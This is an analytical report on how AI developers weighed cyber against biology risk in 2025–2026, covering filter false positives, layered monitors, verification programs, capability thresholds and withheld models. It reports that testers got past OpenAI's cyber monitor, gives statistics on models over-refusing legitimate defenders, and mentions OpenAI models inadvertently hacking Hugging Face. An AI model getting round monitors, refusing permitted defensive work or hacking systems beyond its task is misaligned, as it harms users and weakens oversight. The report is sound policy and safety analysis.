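Because legitimate security requests are so common, even an accurate filter makes many mistakes. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Now suppose that a narrower field has the same number of malicious requests but only 20,000 legitimate ones that resemble them, and that the filter is equally accurate there. All of these numbers are invented:

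| | Security | Narrower field |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate look-alikes | 999,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 200 |
| Share of blocked requests that are malicious | 9% | 83% |

In security, the filter blocks more than ten legitimate requests for every malicious one, compared with about one legitimate request for every five malicious ones in the narrower field. To match that lower ratio, the filter would have to wrongly block only 0.02 percent of legitimate security requests, one-fiftieth of its current rate.

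In the break-even rule, C, the cost of safeguards, includes wrongly blocked requests. If each one does about the same harm in both fields, this part of C is 50 times as large in security, even though the filter is equally good and stops just as many attackers. A biology filter can therefore be worth using at a lower probability of danger than an equally good security filter.

### Defenders who were refused

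The best evidence on AI models wrongly refusing defenders comes from a competition in which American student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to three AI models released in 2024. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent, and Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, 6.6 percent.

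The models refused most often in some of the most useful work. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of requests about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5 percent of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests.

The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in an authorized exercise, and 11.6 percent of the others. Students who mentioned permission may have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues tried the same tasks again without the explanations, and refusals fell to 13.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them.

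These rates overstate how often the models refused outright, because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional. The models are old, and their refusals came from their training rather than from separate classifiers like Anthropic's. But the finding about permission probably applies to newer models too, because an attacker can type the same claim as a defender, and a model that accepted it would be easy to fool. A developer that wants to take permission into account has to verify it outside the conversation.

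### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI built such a check into its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. It used four layers.

OpenAI's first safeguard was training the model to help with most security questions, withhold high-risk details, and refuse harmful actions such as stealing passwords from other people's systems. The second was an automated monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model sorted them by category of risk. OpenAI could then send risky requests to a less capable model.

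The monitor raised many false alarms when OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including borderline requests and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The model caught 77.8 percent of the risky requests and 88.8 percent of the risky answers, but only 37.1 percent of the requests it flagged, and 24.1 percent of the answers, were actually risky. It would probably do better on ordinary conversations, though real attackers are rare, which tends to raise the share of flags that are false. OpenAI chose to catch more attackers and accept more false alarms, and acknowledged that these could overwhelm its human reviewers and delay them in finding the real attackers.

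The third layer tracked each account over time. OpenAI had concluded that it could judge serious cyber risk better from whole campaigns than from single actions. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of an attack has a 10 percent chance of setting off the monitor, and each step of legitimate work has a 1 percent chance. A filter that looks at one step at a time would miss 90 percent of the attacker's steps. But if OpenAI reviewed every account with at least three alarms in 50 steps, it would review about 89 percent of attackers and 1.4 percent of legitimate users.

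This works only if attackers set off more alarms than defenders do. A professional penetration tester may set off just as many, and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. OpenAI therefore added identity checks as a fourth layer. At first, anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced cyber abilities, but people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber program to keep using them. Members could use the model to test systems for weaknesses, write exploits and study malware, but they could lose access if they often sought help with harmful actions.

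OpenAI's monitor was much easier to get past than Anthropic's biology classifiers. Testers found several techniques that worked on every test request, and the British government's AI Security Institute developed a widely effective one in about ten hours. The comparison is loose because the companies used different tests, and some of OpenAI's testers attacked the monitor with an earlier model behind it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway, reasoning that people who got past the monitor could still lose their accounts.

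OpenAI then went further toward basing access on who the user is instead of what they ask. In April 2026, a month after releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking under the same class of safeguards, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for defensive work, and opened it to thousands of developers, Neowin reports. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, according to The Decoder: the public model, a middle level with looser filters for defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had the fewest restrictions and was for authorized penetration testing. OpenAI also tightened the login rules for its most permissive models, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Login security matters here because an attacker who steals a vetted user's account also gets that user's permissions.

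### Anthropic's cyber classifiers and verification program

With Fable 5, Anthropic relied more on blocking. The model is the same underlying system as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders, so Fable 5 could have been dangerous without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches mostly harmless material.

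The margin was larger than for any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. At launch, Anthropic expected the safeguards on all topics combined to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Later that month, it trained a stricter cyber classifier to close a gap that outside researchers had found. The new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

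Anthropic made the classifier's false positives less disruptive by sending blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. An engineer whose harmless question triggered the classifier would still usually get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

For people who need more, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access, as of October 2026:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Limit on users |
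|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

Applicants must prove who they are and describe their work. An organization's own penetration testers must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Outside firms can offer evidence such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. At every level of access, the company forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data, and it normally requires users to let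 it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

These checks supply some of the context that a request lacks, but they apply to people and organizations, not to each target. A dishonest employee of an approved firm could still use Claude against a system the firm has no right to test, and Anthropic would have to detect that through monitoring. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block work it has approved.

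### Biology becomes harder to filter

Fable 5 also showed that the narrow target of biology safeguards can widen. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology requests, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex tasks, so Anthropic had to worry about the model helping with professional research as well as helping novices.

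Many legitimate projects in professional biology resemble weapons work. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic parts of snake venom. As in cyber, the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon, depending on who is doing it.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not rely on Fable 5. Anthropic later set up a verification program for life scientists too.

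Anthropic accepted far more false alarms in biology in 2026 than it had in 2025 because it believed misuse could be catastrophic. It said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic was therefore willing to use an imprecise classifier as a safeguard once it thought the danger was great enough.

### A reason to delay, or to build something else?

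Security requests were hard to filter, which was a good reason not to copy the biology classifiers for cybersecurity in 2025. A filter that blocked ten defenders for each attacker would have been hard to justify for models as limited at hacking as Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

False alarms were a much weaker reason to have no stricter safeguards ready, because a developer can reduce the harm they do without a better filter. In the example above, the filter wrongly blocked 9,990 legitimate security requests. If the developer sent them to a weaker model that could handle 80 percent of them well enough, only 1,998 would go without an adequate answer. If half of the 9,990 requests came from vetted users who were exempt from the filter, that number would fall to 999, a tenth of the original. Attackers would benefit too, since they could get answers from the weaker model and some might pass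 the vetting. But a developer can limit that benefit by choosing a weaker model that adds little to existing tools.

Neither classifiers nor vetted access required a breakthrough. Anthropic already had vetted access for biology in May 2025, and Google was filtering cyber requests by November. OpenAI said its cyber safeguards took several months of work, and it launched them in February 2026 with weaknesses it had already measured.

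For the strongest models, the difficulty can instead be a reason to delay release. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough for general release of a model like Mythos. It released Fable 5 the same month by accepting less precise safeguards.

A system for vetting people takes longer to build than a filter. In October 2026 Anthropic aimed to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand was slowing its reviews. A developer that starts vetting only once a model is dangerous will have to keep many legitimate defenders waiting or let them in with less checking.

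## Did the two risks face the same standard of evidence?

Filters and vetting take months to build, so a developer must decide how much evidence of danger to require before using them. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI required less evidence for biology than for cyber. For biology, both applied a rule-out standard or something close to it. For cyber, OpenAI used something closer to a rule-in standard, and Anthropic had no threshold. The charge is that, when in doubt, they took precautions in biology but carried on as usual in cyber.

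### What the documents establish

The charge that the companies required more evidence for cyber risk than for biological risk rests mostly on their own statements. Anthropic left cyber out of the rule-out promise in its 2025 policy, and OpenAI described its biology decision as precautionary. Neither company wrote that cyber should need more proof, so critics have to infer it from the companies' decisions. Those decisions don't show that either company intended to treat cyber less cautiously.

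OpenAI could reply that it did rule out High each time, because under its three-skill test a model that fell short on any one skill was below High. The disagreement would then be about how easily a model could be cleared.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a model that has really reached High passes each of three tests 85 percent of the time, that a model below High passes each one 20 percent of the time, and that the results are independent:

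| Stricter safeguards apply if the model passes | Chance of missing a High model | Chance of restricting a model below High |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 39% | 1% |
| At least one test | 0.3% | 49% |

Real scores tend to rise together, so the two rules would differ less in practice. But OpenAI used the stricter rule for cyber. In biology, it applied the stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent after the model beat the human benchmark on some tests and missed it on others.

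Anthropic's position is harder to defend. It said the right cyber threshold was unclear, but the same policy included a way to handle an unclear threshold. To rule out a dangerous ability to automate AI research, Anthropic checked for something easier, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company aimed to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 standard against theft by the time a model reached that checkpoint. It could have set a similar checkpoint for cyber without deciding where the final threshold belonged. It could also have acted without any threshold, because its policy allowed it to release a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, as it explained when it activated ASL-3.

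### Weak tests and a cautious conclusion

The biology evidence was not strong either. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, examined the tests of eight companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is very hard to interpret. In one popular set, the model has to find errors that researchers have inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The tests also didn't measure the physical skills that people learn only by practice, and barely covered how an attacker would get access to a laboratory.

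Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests left the danger plausible and nobody had better ones.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) drew a different lesson from weak tests. They wanted policy to aim for more precise accounts of how models add to the risk of physical harm, and for realistic experiments with proper controls, instead of relying on assessments without scientific validity. That is good advice about research, but a company with a finished model has to make decisions about it before the research is done.

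Ho and Berg's reasoning suits that situation better, and it isn't specific to biology. OpenAI acknowledged that its cyber tests also had important limitations. A developer that treats weak tests as a reason for caution in one field needs a further argument for treating them as reassuring in the other.

### How much readers could check

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) came close to making the charge about cyber directly. He complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores that often looked strong and then declared their models safe without explaining why, especially in biology and cyber. OpenAI, for example, had said its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous. But its Deep Research solved 70 percent of them without using the internet, and OpenAI did not say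 what score it would have considered dangerous. Anthropic gave no scores for Claude Opus 4 on its three cyber ranges, although the weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them.

He also thought the companies' tests failed to draw out everything their models could do. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the number of attempts a test allows could easily determine whether a cyber result looks safe.

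Stein-Perlman made the same complaints about biology, however, so his evidence better supports the claim that developers explained their conclusions poorly than the claim that they held the two risks to different standards. He could not tell why OpenAI thought its model o3 was still below the High threshold in biology, or how Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 4. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also found reporting limited in places and recommended that developers be more transparent. Ho and Berg had to guess what Anthropic's "raw uplift" limit of 0.8 meant. If they guessed correctly, it adds no information, because it is the company's 5× limit in another form (1 − 1/5 = 0.8).

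By November 2025 the difference between the fields was clearer. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic set a limit for the higher biology threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programs. The model came extremely close to that limit, with an uplift of 1.97× in a trial that used written answers, but a reader could at least see how narrow the margin was. In cyber, most of the tests had become too easy for the model, and Anthropic neither set a limit nor explained how the results supported its conclusion that the model posed no catastrophic risk. The conclusion was probably right in both fields, but a reader would have to believe it mainly because earlier models had not been dangerous and this one was not a huge step beyond them.

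One proposal would add warning levels below the main thresholds. Thresholds that describe a finished weapon or a complete attack bias developers toward concluding that a model has not crossed them, because one missing step is enough to support that conclusion, while the opposite conclusion requires evidence about nearly the whole process. Under the proposal, developers would commit in advance to stronger protections when a model removes a particular bottleneck. They could measure this by how much faster people finish a task with the model, or how often a person has to correct it.

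The proposal concerns biology, but it fits cyber at least as well. A warning level based only on the ability to find and exploit flaws could have started some of OpenAI's cyber safeguards sooner. Google's alert thresholds were already a version of this idea, but its first cyber alert led mainly to more testing. A warning level is therefore of little use unless the developer says in advance which safeguards it will trigger.

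### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether the biology precautions were necessary came nine months after Anthropic took them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4, with its classifiers switched off.

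Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Nobody gave participants protocols or told them which materials to use.

AI made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Other results were more favorable to AI:

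- In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.
- When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

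The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On computer-based tasks, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on some tests.

The trial was too small to be conclusive because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so more skilled users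 might have got more help from the models.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a piece published by METR (2026) that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He also stressed that the trial covered only one danger, a novice doing laboratory work. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first. That may be true, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 thresholds for stricter safeguards were about people without specialist training, so the trial is direct evidence on the danger the companies had named.

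### Documented attacks and hypothetical ones

While those novices were struggling with DNA assembly, criminals were using Claude to extort organizations, and a state-sponsored espionage campaign followed within weeks. Anthropic had published accounts of both campaigns by mid-November 2025, when the case for biological risk still depended on tests and expert judgment.

Trials with people produced similar evidence in the two fields. RAND's cyber trial was about the same size as the laboratory trial and also found little measurable benefit from chatbots. The real attacks therefore make the evidence stronger for cyber, at least on whether models were already useful to attackers. The attacks don't show that a model could cause a catastrophe, and most of the espionage group's attempts failed.

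It would be unfair to judge the decisions of May and July 2025 by later evidence. In May, Anthropic had only a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, which found no uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well with or without AI. The criticism is stronger for November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, still with no cyber threshold, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High while predicting that models would soon cross that threshold.

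Some writers think the companies were more cautious about the wrong risk. *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* (eurydicelives) argues that catastrophic malware is considerably more plausible than an AI-made biological weapon, because there are fewer obstacles to making and releasing it. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* (Mauroni) doubts the biological danger in general. Others object that the safeguards hinder legitimate work. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's limits frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists. According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an Anthropic model refused to discuss making caffeine in baker's yeast. Both complaints date from 2026, when Anthropic's biology filters were much broader, so they are weak evidence about the narrow filters of 2025.

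### The case for demanding more proof in cyber

A developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence of risk in a field where a mistake would be much worse. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls a biological attack unlikely but unusually severe, because a virus could spread far beyond its first target. It adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without strong biology safeguards, even though he could not say for sure that it was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

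These are good reasons to be cautious about biology, but they don't explain how much less cautious a company should be about cyber. Anthropic also acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the biological risk was.

A further defense is that developers have less need to guess about cyber ability because they can measure it directly and cheaply. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. RAND later had an AI agent complete a set of hacking challenges for less than $20 in total.

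That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many leading models score so highly on routine cyber tests that developers and outside testers struggle to measure their real ability. Fast testing also helps attackers. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes how an openly available model, GLM 5.1, answered the caffeine question with a plan that mixed established methods with invented parts and aimed for a yield more than 100,000 times the published ones. A biologist might need weeks to discover such a mistake, whereas a hacker can use software to rule out a false idea in seconds. A model that is often wrong may therefore be very useful to a hacker but of little use to a bioterrorist.

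Developers can also correct their mistakes more easily in cyber than in biology, provided they run the model on their own servers. METR published Righetti's argument that a few months at a higher level of risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later. He excluded cases where the stakes are intolerably high. A pandemic is the obvious example, since it might come without warning.

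This can work in cyber only if developers change something in response to small failures. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection after each of the 2025 campaigns. Those were real corrections, but it did not add a cyber threshold to its policy that year, so the evidence did not change the requirements for its next model. METR also published Righetti's advice that companies should have safeguards tested and ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them. That applies equally to cyber, where a developer can correct a mistake quickly only if it has already built the correction.

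### Putting numbers on the difference

The break-even rule shows how large a difference in standards the defense could justify. The break-even chance is C / (r × L), where C is the cost of the safeguards, r is the share of harm they prevent, and L is the extra harm from a dangerous model.

Suppose that in biology L is 1,000, r is 0.5 and C is 10, in any unit of harm. The break-even chance is 10 / 500, or 2 percent. Suppose that in cyber L is 100 because attacks do less harm, r is 0.3 because filters miss more attackers, and C is 15 because the filters block more legitimate work. The break-even chance is 15 / 30, or 50 percent. With these numbers, a company that thought each danger had a 10 percent chance of being real should add safeguards for biology but not for cyber, and it would be consistent in doing so.

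But the numbers are invented, and modest changes to them have large effects:

| Case | L | r | C | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, as above | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 2% |
| Biology, one-fifth of the harm | 200 | 0.5 | 10 | 10% |
| Biology, one-fifth of the harm and three times the cost | 200 | 0.5 | 30 | 30% |
| Cyber, as above | 100 | 0.3 | 15 | 50% |
| Cyber, three times the harm | 300 | 0.3 | 15 | 17% |
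| Cyber, safeguards as effective as in biology | 100 | 0.5 | 15 | 30% |
| Cyber, vetted access cuts the cost by two-thirds | 100 | 0.3 | 5 | 17% |
| Cyber, all three changes | 300 | 0.5 | 5 | 3% |

In the original example, the break-even chance is 25 times as high for cyber as for biology. The difference in harm accounts for a factor of 10, and the effectiveness and cost of the safeguards account for only 2.5. So the difficulty of filtering security requests and the value of AI to defenders could not justify such a gap by themselves. The case for treating cyber risk less cautiously depends mostly on how much more harm a dangerous model would do in biology.

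Nobody knows well how much AI raises the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that chance only to double even if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The expected cost of a doubling depends on the initial chance. Assume that COVID-19 cost $163 trillion, counting deaths, and that the doubling also holds for pandemics of that size. If the yearly chance of people causing such a pandemic is otherwise 1 in 1,000, doubling it adds $163 billion a year in expected harm. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, doubling it adds $1.6 billion a year, well below the cost of a fairly small increase in cybercrime.

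Companies that want to hold the two risks to different standards need to publish their risk estimates, even if only as wide ranges. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state the greatest risk they will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. If a company doesn't state this limit, outsiders can only infer it from the safeguards the company chooses, and can't easily tell if the company later relaxes it.

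The estimates would also make particular decisions easier to judge. If OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would add cyber safeguards once there was a 50 percent chance that a model had High capability, it might have followed its own rule by waiting for GPT-5.3-Codex to pass all three tests. If it had said 3 percent, keeping ordinary safeguards on the model it released in November would have been very hard to reconcile with its prediction that month that models would soon cross the threshold.

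## Claude Mythos Preview and Astra in 2026: cyber becomes a reason to hold models back

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and again set no threshold for cyber. In April it decided not to release its most capable model to the public, largely because of the model's cyber abilities. By September OpenAI had concluded that one of its models was Critical in cyber.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

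In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, Anthropic listed four kinds of model that call for stronger protections:

- models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- models that help expert-backed teams make new ones
- models with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage
- models that automate or greatly speed up research in sensitive fields.

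The list does not include cyberattacks. It also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 policy had covered. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8 without adding a cyber threshold.

A narrower definition of catastrophe may be part of the reason. In 2023 Anthropic counted hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. In version 3 the term meant the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A costly wave of cybercrime would meet the old definition but probably not the new one. But many attacks by novices with known biological weapons would also fall short of the new definition, and Anthropic kept its threshold for those.

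A cyber threshold would also have bound Anthropic less than in 2025. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives his own views. He expects developers to spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that a risk is low or to convince others that it is high. He gives the example of biology, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after activating ASL-3.

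On April 2 Anthropic clarified that it could take steps such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. It used similar discretion that month with Claude Mythos Preview.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, the day the new policy took effect. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model solved all 35 Cybench challenges it attempted, on all ten tries at each. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39. Cybench had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied more on tests with real software.

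One of these, CyberGym, tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in an open-source project from a description of it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 percent of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier Claude model.

Another test measured whether Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into attacks. Anthropic gave it crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked for a working exploit. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced one only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could exploit four separate flaws. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these were not complete attacks on a Firefox user.

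The model also found zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers with little human direction, and often wrote exploits for them. This comes close to the first part of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a model to find and exploit such flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that outside testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done so. It failed on a test range that imitated industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The results suggest that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself. In 2025 Anthropic had named attacks on poorly protected targets as one of the dangers at its informal ASL-3 level.

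### Project Glasswing and the reasons for withholding the model

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations also received access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.

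The company later added utilities and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate counts against the argument that a single cyberattack does limited harm, although being affected might mean only a short outage.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not releasing the model generally. The abilities that helped defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them, and the company did not yet have the safeguards to prevent this. In the announcement, which the programmer and AI writer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic said it still had to make progress on safeguards that could "detect and block the model’s most dangerous outputs". It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

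Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". So a developer can be very cautious about a danger for which it has set no threshold, but the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from making the opposite choice. SecureBio calls the early access for defenders an ad hoc success that was possible only because one company chose to act responsibly.

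### The same model's biology results

Anthropic concluded that the biological risk from even a general release of Mythos Preview would probably have been acceptable. It has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns novices and known weapons. At the time, CB-2 covered significant help for stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, in making new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

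Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached CB-1, but applied strong classifiers anyway. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the model had not reached CB-2 and that the risk from new weapons would stay low even with general access.

More than a dozen experts rated the help they got from the model on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts found it good at combining published research but poor at judging which ideas would work, and it often proposed elaborate plans instead of simple ones.

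In a separate trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. The table shows the results next to two of the cyber tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's bar for a notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% | None given |
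| Separate Firefox flaws exploited | 1, unreliably | 4 | None given |
| Average critical failures in a virus protocol (fewer is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 | Below 1.8 |

Claude Mythos Preview had improved in both biology and cyber. Anthropic could cite a threshold in biology that the model had clearly not reached. Anthropic still had not set one for cyber, but a precise threshold mattered less by then because the model was finding flaws in real products.

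Anthropic also used different safeguards for Glasswing partners in each field. It monitored their cyber requests for misuse but did not block them, since blocking would have defeated the purpose of the project. It kept the biology classifiers on, with exemptions only for approved users. Vetting a company as a defender of software does not show that its employees need help with biological viruses, so the biology filters hindered these partners very little.

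### A 90-minute deadline for Claude Fable

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to the public. According to a second-hand account from SecureBio, US officials soon feared that people could get around the safeguards and reach the model's full cyber abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic responded by withdrawing it worldwide, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality in that time.

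The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to bring it back, and Anthropic restored access. The order didn't match the danger, because an American criminal who got past the safeguards could have done as much damage as a foreign one. SecureBio's main complaint is that officials passed on their concerns through informal talks, with no established way to test the safeguards or explain the decision.

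### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI ran into a similar problem before releasing its next major model, Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber, which it had concluded only the night before. The most capable of its earlier models had been at High. OpenAI based its conclusion on expert views and several days of internal tests, which showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. It published no scores with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra was to Critical.

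The restrictions applied to OpenAI's own work as well as to any future release. The company:

- moved high-risk testing into isolated environments, with limited access to networks and tools
- strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights
- monitored everything that Astra did as an agent, including during training, with automated monitors that read its written reasoning and could trigger a security response
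- paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

OpenAI compared this to June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology and it described how it would strengthen safeguards. It wrote that it was "applying the same principle here". The comparison is fair insofar as OpenAI acted in both cases before it had established that a model had reached the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the August assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

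But the comparison leaves out the months in between. OpenAI did not apply this principle to cyber at the High level until GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three of its tests. Astra posed a higher level of danger, at which OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development as well as before release. The pause also suggests some of OpenAI's internal work was not ready for a model this capable.

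OpenAI held the model back only briefly. On September 1 it said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. The public version was called GPT-6 Astra. Under these terms, even a Critical rating delayed general access only to the strongest cyber abilities.

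### Models that hacked without an attacker

Some of the year's incidents did not involve a malicious user. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this and that Astra had not been involved.

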